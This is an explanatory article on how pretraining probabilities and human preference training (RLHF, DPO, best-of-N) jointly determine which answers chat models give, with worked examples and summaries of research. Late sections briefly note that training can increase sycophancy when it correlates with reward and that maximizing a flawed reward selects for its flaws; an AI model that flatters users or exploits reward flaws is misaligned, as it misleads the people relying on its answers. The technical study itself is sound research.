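# How pretraining likelihood and human preference training together shape what language models say

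## The two training objectives and how a language model ranks outputs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build chat models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it includes preference training, which relies on judgements about which of two answers is better. Pretraining favours text that resembles what people have written, while preference training favours text that people pick when they compare answers. These often coincide, but not always. Both kinds of training affect the finished chat model, and their combined effect determines which answers a user is likely to see.

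### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or a piece of one. From the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a text that begins "So long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut down to four words, logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

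Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss at each position is

loss = −log P(actual next token | tokens so far).

The loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms) if the real text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, which raises the probability of tokens that occurred and lowers the probability of those that did not. The loss does not depend on whether the text was true or helpful.

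The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, here −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one, which gives short answers an advantage unrelated to their quality. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

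### Why the likeliest text can be false or useless

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. A draft chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduces a well-known example from an early GPT model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since such requests often come in lists, but it is worthless as an answer.

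A model can also rank a false answer above a true one, and an example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. Suppose a user types "Does lightning ever strike the same place twice?" and a model has only six possible answers.

| Answer | First token | Rest of the answer | Whole answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, never. | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| No, hardly ever. | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
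| Yes, it can. | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Yes, it does. | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Yes, quite often. | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Yes. Tall towers take many strikes a year. | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The most likely of the six answers is the false one, because it repeats the fixed wording of a proverb, while the probability of the true answer is split among several phrasings. The answer about towers is arguably the most useful, but it ranks near the bottom.

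### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out OpenAI's classic remedy. The researchers hired 40 contractors to help train the base model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Most accounts of the subject are still organized around the method's three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team continued training the model on them. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different data. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions.

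An example in Lambert's book shows how much post-training as a whole can change a model's output. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. SFT can teach that format, but it trains the model token by token towards one given answer and includes no examples of what to avoid.

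Preference training uses pairwise comparisons. Labellers read several answers to the same prompt and say which they like better, which is generally easier than writing a good answer. OpenAI's labellers compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Some teams record the strength of each preference on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce it to a win or loss before training. Labellers give these judgments on request, whereas recommender systems train on clicks and watch time.

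The preferred answer in a pair need not be a good one. In one published pair, a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred reply is that it can help "but may make you stink", while the other calls garlic possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. The preferred reply makes the more modest claim, but the preference does not establish that garlic works.

To get from pairs to a score for any answer, developers train a reward model. They typically take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in one that outputs a single number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from the statistics of paired comparisons:

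P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a labeller prefers the answer about towers to "Yes, it can.", and the reward model currently scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a predicted 82% chance of the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 18%, the loss would be 1.70, and the correction to the score difference would be about four and a half times as strong. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the predicted chance or the loss. Since every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the data determine only the differences between those answers' scores, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by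 itself.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT) without any human labels. The reward model scores each complete answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO) in OpenAI's case, then changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

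Chasing the score alone would typically make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, Jurafsky and Martin warn. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model this step starts from, usually the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and gives the reward less influence. The objective's exact solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so the probabilities from pretraining, as modified by SFT, still affect the result of preference training.

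Ouyang and colleagues also added the pretraining objective to preference training by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining text. Preference training had lowered their models' scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension. The added updates greatly reduced these drops without making the answers less popular with labellers. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

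*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, summarises direct preference optimization (DPO) as using the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and generates no new answers during training.

### Four meanings of "ranks highest"

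It is easy to say that a model ranks one answer above another, and there are at least four things this could mean.

In the lightning example, the **most probable whole answer** is "No, never." For real models, it can be an empty string. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys work on translation systems in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned one. The paper borrows a coin example to explain how the most probable sequence can be so untypical. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet almost every real run is a near-even mix of heads and tails.

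Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model would have this problem if its training data contained a little noise. If one training answer in ten thousand were blank, a perfect model would give a blank answer a probability of 10⁻⁴, far above the roughly 10⁻³¹ for any particular hundred-token answer. They also computed the exact most probable sequences for several variants of LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, and still found degenerate ones.

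**The most probable next token** here is "Yes", at 0.60. Choosing the most probable token at every step can miss the most probable whole answer. In this case it produces "Yes, it can.", whose total probability of 0.18 is half that of the most probable whole answer.

The reward model's score for an answer does not depend on how likely the language model is to write it, so the answer about towers can have the highest reward with a probability of only 0.12. A high score alone does not get an answer shown to users. One way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Eight draws from the lightning model would have about a 64% chance of including the answer about towers.

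In a toy example with six possible answers, the **most often sampled** string is the most probable one. Real answers are long enough that the same string may never come up twice, so the useful measure is the total probability of all the wordings that share a message. By that measure, "yes" wins the lightning question 60 to 40, although the most probable single answer is "no". *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) measured the gap between sampled and high-probability outputs in translation models. It drew 1,000 samples per sentence and checked whether they included the output of beam search, a standard method of looking for high-probability text. In the hardest setting, with little training data and text from an unfamiliar domain, the samples included that output for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. Empty outputs, which may well have been the most probable in many cases, appeared about once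 per thousand samples when they appeared at all.

Users of a chat model mostly encounter the fourth kind of ranking. Preference training affects them by changing the probabilities the model samples from. The reward model is usually not used after the chat model is deployed.

### What decoding and temperature change

Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output each time. Sampling is the usual choice for open-ended conversation, but Welleck and colleagues call greedy decoding widely used and cite Google's Gemini report as an example. Jurafsky and Martin say greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text, but their claim that people therefore do not use it with large language models in practice is a little too strong.

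Plain sampling picks odd tokens often enough to spoil sentences because there are so many of them, even though each is improbable. Some methods exclude these tokens by allowing only the k most probable tokens, or only the top tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. The most common adjustment is temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. For "So long and thanks for", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

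Because temperature acts on one token at a time, lowering it moves the output towards the greedy answer rather than the most probable whole answer. In the lightning example (treating the rest of each answer as a single step), the share of users who see the false answer "No, never." falls from 36% at temperature 1 to about 30% at 0.5 and under 2% at 0.1. If "No" had been the most probable first token by even a small margin, nearly all users would have seen the false answer at 0.1. Temperature also affects how varied a model's outputs look, so comparing variety between two models is informative only if they use the same decoding settings.

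### Pipelines in 2025 and 2026

The three steps of 2022 are now part of a longer process. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely run the pipeline just once; they keep updating the comparisons, prompts and reward models. Training can also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. This check does not depend on human preferences.

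Lambert traces the change through published training recipes. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that popularized verifiable rewards, used large-scale training on checkable problems near the start and added preference reward models in a final mixed stage. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then training a single final model to match them on text the final model generates. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Recipes still differ considerably between laboratories.

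Some of what is called human preference training now also uses comparisons made by machines. The DPO stage of Olmo 3, a later open model from the Allen Institute for AI, relies heavily on them, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes in detail. For 125,000 pairs, the developers simply labeled a large model's answer the winner and a much smaller model's answer the loser. For another portion, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the output of 23 open models. Such labels are cheap and plentiful, but they can carry over the judging model's biases.

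Likelihood and preference interact mainly in the stage that uses comparisons from people or models. Lambert associates that stage largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, and associates verifiable rewards with gains in areas such as mathematics. How much of the leading models' comparison data still comes from people is not public.

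## Theory: the formula that combines model probability with reward

The preference training objective has an exact solution, which shows how much more reward an unlikely answer needs to overtake a likely one.

### Deriving the formula

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for an answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is

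J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

This looks like a KL divergence between q and the quantities p(y) exp(r(y)/β), except that those quantities do not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

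q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now q* is a proper probability distribution. Substituting Z q*(y) for p(y) exp(r(y)/β) gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so J is largest when q equals q*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states the last line as a single identity and adds the necessary conditions that Z is positive and finite and that the average reward and the divergences are finite.

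The identity also applies to a partly trained model. The model's score is below the best possible score by exactly β times its KL divergence from q*, so any method that raises the score also moves the model closer to q*, which is fixed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole analysis on this point.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because the sum covers every possible answer. Fortunately, it cancels when two answers a and b are compared:

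log [q*(a) / q*(b)] = log [p(a) / p(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β.

On this logarithmic scale, the two signals add. An answer that is ten times less likely than its rival under the reference model becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by β × log 10, or about 2.3β. If it is a thousand times less likely, its reward must be higher by about 6.9β.

### Three answers and a changing β

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with the invented probabilities and rewards below. The last three columns apply the formula.

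| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, for example, the three products are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68 and 0.05 × 20.1 = 1.00. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.38, gives the β = 1 column. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap of 3 between C and A means about 95% of raters would pick C over A.

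C and A are equally likely when 3/β equals log(0.70/0.05), which happens at a β of about 1.14. As β falls, C becomes more likely than B at about 1.24, and B becomes more likely than A at about 0.97. A fairly small change in β, from 1.25 to 0.95, therefore reverses the order of all three answers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two good answers, one better but less likely. The formula predicted that the order would switch at β = 0.132, and in the trained policies it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

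The example also shows that always giving the best answer can lower a model's score under this objective. At β = 1, a model that always answered C would get a reward of 3 minus a penalty of log 20 (about 2.996), for a total near zero. The reference model scores 0.40, and the mixture in the table scores 0.87.

Reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore have a stronger or weaker effect in one recipe than in another, depending on the scale of the reward model's scores.

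### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue for a penalty because the best policy without one puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer (or splits it among ties). This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising a reward made text less fluent and less varied.

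With the penalty, the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and then rescales. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that an answer is good, and q* is the posterior.

Subtracting a constant from all the rewards so that the highest is zero doesn't change the result, and it lets us treat the evidence, exp(r/β), as the probability that an answer passes a test. Someone could then sample from q* without any training by drawing answers from the reference model, keeping each one with that probability, and drawing again after a failure. In the example at β = 1, A passes 5% of the time, B 14% and C always. It takes about eight draws on average to get an answer that passes, and the passing answers are A, B and C in the proportions 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. Halving β is equivalent to requiring each answer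 to pass the same test twice, and at β = 0.1 an answer must pass the β = 1 test ten times in a row.

Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it. A trained model can perform poorly because q* was a poor target or because the model did not match it closely enough, and the two problems need different fixes.

They also argue that the KL term is the main reason RLHF works. Without it, reward maximisation degenerates, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well. This is a reasonable argument for thinking in terms of target distributions, but the reward is still just as important because the target depends on it.

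The authors acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. They also had no explanation for why average reward in Anthropic's RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula does imply such a relation for small departures from the starting model, with a gain in reward of about σᵣ√(2·KL), where σᵣ is the standard deviation of rewards among that model's answers. However, this result compares the optimal models for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed models during training.

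### Does RLHF condition the pretrained model?

A stronger idea, developed alongside the Bayesian reading, is often called the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. A prompt conditions the model, which then predicts what would follow if the prompt's text existed. They suggest that fine-tuning with a KL penalty can be another way to condition the model. On this view, a chat model still predicts text, but only the kind that would earn a high reward.

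The match is exact when the reward is either yes or no and "no" rules an answer out completely. For example, if an assistant must never swear, the target removes every answer with a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. With graded rewards, the repeated test plays the same role. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) is a doctoral thesis organised around conditioning. It also applies the idea more literally, by training models from the start to imitate web text given a score for how well the text fits human preferences. This method did better on alignment and on resistance to adversarial prompts than the other ways of pretraining with feedback that the thesis tested.

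The formula only partly supports the hypothesis. It gives the best distribution for each prompt, while the hypothesis also concerns how a trained network behaves on prompts unlike those in training. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the predictive view fits RLHF. They also stress that a predictor can be conditioned only on observations. A model can learn to predict text that a rater would approve, but that text may be false, because a rater would approve a convincing mistake as well as a correct answer.

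### One best answer or a spread?

In online discussions of the Bayesian paper, some alignment researchers objected that people often want the answer that looks best, and that the best choice is not random. If someone needs ten different drafts, they argued, the reward should favor differences between drafts, and closeness to web text is a strange way to get them. They considered the penalty useful mainly because it keeps a model trying new answers during training and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

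Defenders replied that human feedback may never be good enough to reward truth itself on hard questions. Maximizing a flawed reward would then select for its flaws, and staying close to existing text gives some protection. Korbak thought the disagreement depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a range of texts.

If A in the worked example is a common misconception and C is the correct answer, the perfectly trained model at β = 1 still repeats the misconception 29% of the time, which is too often for a reference tool. But if the reward model has overrated C by mistake, the same 29% is a useful hedge against that error. A single β applies to every prompt, so it has to work for both factual questions, which may have one right answer, and requests for stories, which have many.

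### DPO turns the formula around

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted a model that knows about a misconception held by half the population without repeating it half the time. Their method starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log [q*(y) / p(y)] + β log Z.

Any trained model is therefore the exact optimum for some reward, and comparing its probabilities with the reference model's reveals that reward. The quantity β log [q(y)/p(y)] is the implicit reward. It leaves out the term with Z, but that term is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

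P(a preferred to b) = σ( β log [q(a)/p(a)] − β log [q(b)/p(b)] ).

DPO trains the language model to make the labellers' choices probable under this equation. It uses the same loss that developers use to train a reward model, but with the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate score. The loss has no KL penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint enters only through the reference model.

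In the three-answer example at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.87, 0.13 and 2.13. Each is 0.87 below the original reward, so the differences between answers are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form loses no generality under mild assumptions, because rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal model.

The worse DPO's implicit reward currently orders a pair of responses, the larger the update. In experiments without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

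An implicit reward measures how far training has moved an answer's probability, regardless of where it started. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) stress in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that a DPO model can therefore order a pair correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer e²⁰ times the probability of the chosen one, as can easily happen with long texts, and β is 0.1. The trained model gives the two answers equal probability only when the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, which corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a labeller prefers it. If only 80% of labellers prefer the chosen answer, perfect training on the DPO objective stops at a smaller difference and leaves the rejected answer more probable.

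### How best-of-N reweights answers

Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's weights alone, but it too produces a new distribution over answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it down exactly for the case where no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the chance that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then the probability that y wins among N draws is

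F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ.

The first term is the chance that all N draws score at or below y, and the second removes the cases where all of them score below it. With four draws in the three-answer example, A is selected with probability 0.70⁴ = 0.24, B with 0.57 and C with 0.19. With sixteen draws, the probabilities are 0.003, 0.44 and 0.56.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards. If C's reward were 30 instead of 3, best-of-N would give the same result, while the KL formula would put nearly all the probability on C at every value of β in the table. Best-of-N also cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of N. This limit makes it fairly safe when a reward model wildly overrates a rare answer, but also fairly weak at finding rare good answers.

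Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula many papers have given as the exact value. For sixteen draws in the example, the formula gives 1.83, and the true divergence is 1.58. The gap can grow without limit. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula keeps growing with N. The formula works well when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, as is usual for long texts. Beirami and colleagues also prove that a best-of-N answer beats a single reference answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for four draws.

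### What the formula predicts about variety

Studies often find that models' outputs are less varied after post-training. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that much of this loss follows from the training objective itself, and they derive two effects from the log-odds equation.

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which is reportedly a common value, the better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak, because a probability as small as 10⁻⁴³ satisfies it.

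When two answers earn the same reward, the reward term cancels and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically scores 1. If the reference model writes one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β and several repetitions, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. But under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. So unless the base model wrote 1 almost every time, the training process must have removed variety that the objective would have kept.

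Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. It picks the likeliest good answer z as an anchor and gives each good answer y the reward

r(z) + β log [p(z) / p(y)].

The added term exactly cancels the advantage that p gives to likelier answers, so all the good answers become equally probable. If B and C both count as good in the three-answer example, the probabilities of A, B and C at β = 0.5 change from 0.03, 0.08 and 0.89 to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. However, MARA's probabilities don't reflect how much better C is than B.

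MARA had its largest effects in the toy experiment with 1 and 2, where many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer when trained with the two versions of MARA, against 3.96 and 3.88 with two standard algorithms. A reward model that was not used in training also scored MARA's answers higher. However, a measure of variety in meaning showed no improvement and stayed below the base model's level.

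Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says that the KL penalty only counteracts that term's effect. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability for that outcome, which by the paper's analysis makes probabilities proportional to rewards. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attribute the collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction averages over the trained model's answers, and textbooks describe it as "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on one peak of a target distribution and ignores the rest.

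GX-Chen and colleagues accept the textbook description only for models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can fit both peaks with either direction of the penalty. They also solve the problem with the penalty reversed and find that equally rewarded answers still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Their argument looks right for a fully trained, flexible model, but the direction could still matter earlier in training, when a model has found one good answer and not yet sampled the others.

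### Majorities and minorities

Raters often disagree, and the formula turns their disagreements into something more lopsided. If a share s of raters prefers answer a to answer b and the reward model captures this perfectly, then, as Chen and colleagues show, the ideal trained model's odds are

q*(a) / q*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × [s / (1 − s)]^(1/β).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model has no preference, a β of 0.1 turns an 80–20 split among raters into odds of about a million to one, so the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time.

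The same effect applies to word choice and problem solving. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal model almost always uses it. Slocum and colleagues also imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. At β = 0.1, the model uses the more popular technique in about 98% of attempts, so it rarely tries the other one, even if only that one works.

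Sharpening can also help. Much disagreement between raters is probably carelessness, and in those cases following the majority helps remove errors. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons. The formula treats an 80–20 split over a matter of taste the same as an 80–20 split over a fact that 20% of raters got wrong, because the two look identical in the data.

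Even with β = 1, where the formula uses the raters' odds unchanged, the reference model distorts the result. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to coffee as a suggestion, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times as often as tea. The trained model's odds for coffee are 9 × (30/70), or about 3.9 to 1, so it still suggests coffee 79% of the time. If the reference model gives an answer practically no probability, no ordinary reward can make that answer likely. Xiao and colleagues call the disappearance of minority views in such cases preference collapse.

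To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities the models gave them. In most pairs one answer had nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length partly explain this gap. If so, the result is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because a short "coffee" answer can be far more likely than any one long "tea" answer even when the model suggests tea more often overall.

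The two groups propose related fixes. The KL penalty has two parts: one rewards spread in the trained model's answers (entropy), and the other rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Standard training gives both parts the weight β, while Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight α. The optimum then becomes proportional to p(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). In the three-answer example with β = 0.5 and α = 1, C's share falls from 0.89 to 0.67, and the order of the answers stays the same.

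Raising the sampling temperature is a cruder way to get variety because it acts on one token at a time. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept using the same name, and at a temperature of 1.4 its text broke down into non-words. Their method produced more varied stories with much less damage to the text. It worked best at settings between standard training and full proportional representation of the raters.

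Xiao and colleagues first removed the reference model from the objective but kept the reward for spread. In theory this reproduces the raters' proportions exactly, but OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300, and one Llama-2-7B reply consisted of the word "thank" over and over. They then restored the reference model's influence for answers to which it assigns very low probability, which kept the text readable. Compared with standard RLHF, the mismatch between the language model's and the reward model's preferences fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The failure of the first attempt shows that the reference probabilities help keep the text coherent, even though they also bias the opinions it expresses.

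These predictions all treat the reward as separate from the reference model's probabilities. If raters tend to prefer familiar text (typicality bias), the reward also contains part of the pretraining signal, which is then counted twice. The formula also implies that if a trait such as sycophancy correlates with higher reward among the reference model's answers, training will increase it.

### Assumptions

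The formula describes a fully trained model, and real models can be far from that optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-tuned models gave the preferred answer in a pair at least as much probability as the rejected one. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42% of pairs and Llama 2 7B Chat for 40%. If training had reached the optimum, the median figure across a range of β values would have been 99% for both. Correcting for length raised the measured figures only to 54% and 53%.

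The researchers also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two texts, even on the pairs it trains on. For such pairs, pretraining and SFT influence the final ranking more than the formula implies. However, the test uses specific texts, many of which the model would never write itself, and a model can improve the answers it gives without reordering those texts.

The derivation also assumes that the model can represent q*. It picks the best distribution for each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that improves its output on one prompt can worsen its output on another. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to express q*. Training then produces the closest distribution the network can express, and the exact ratios no longer hold.

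The formula also requires training to include the KL penalty. Some researchers have found that PPO can work without the penalty if it is tuned well, because PPO already limits how far each update moves the model. Without the penalty, the formula has no β, and the exact optimum is the single highest-scoring answer. How close the model stays to its starting point then depends on the step size and when training stops. Even training that includes a penalty may not apply the intended one. GX-Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that GRPO, a popular algorithm for reasoning models, may in effect have estimated the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

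The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but very small ones cause a similar problem. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of 10⁻¹². At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 2.8, which corresponds to 94% of raters preferring it, would make it as likely as an answer whose reference probability is close to one. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces, and a million samples would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including this one. Unless it appears in the comparison data or other changes to the model make it more likely, training will almost certainly not reinforce it.

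## Studies of preference data and reward models: how pretraining enters the reward

In the formula for the ideal trained model, one factor comes from the reference model and the other from the reward. The first carries information about what people write and the second about what people like, and this information overlaps. Raters may like an answer partly because it sounds familiar, and a base model assigns high probability to familiar text. Developers also build reward models out of language models, so a reward model can keep tendencies from pretraining that did not come from the comparisons.

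### Whether raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text among equally good answers. Psychology gives some reason to expect this bias, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and of higher quality.

Two answers usually differ in many ways at once, which makes familiarity hard to separate from quality. The researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset from NVIDIA in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token under a base model, and then they fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which this average was the only ingredient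 of the reward:

P(a rated more helpful than b) = σ( α × [ℓ(a) − ℓ(b)] ).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, and α is the weight to estimate. The estimate is 0.57 with base Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with base GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At α = 0.57, an answer that is one standard deviation more predictable than the other answer wins about 59% of the time.

The researchers also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor. The weights were a little lower, at 0.46 and 0.49. The odds ratios per standard deviation were higher, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for the matched pairs, but only because predictability varies about twice as much in the full set.

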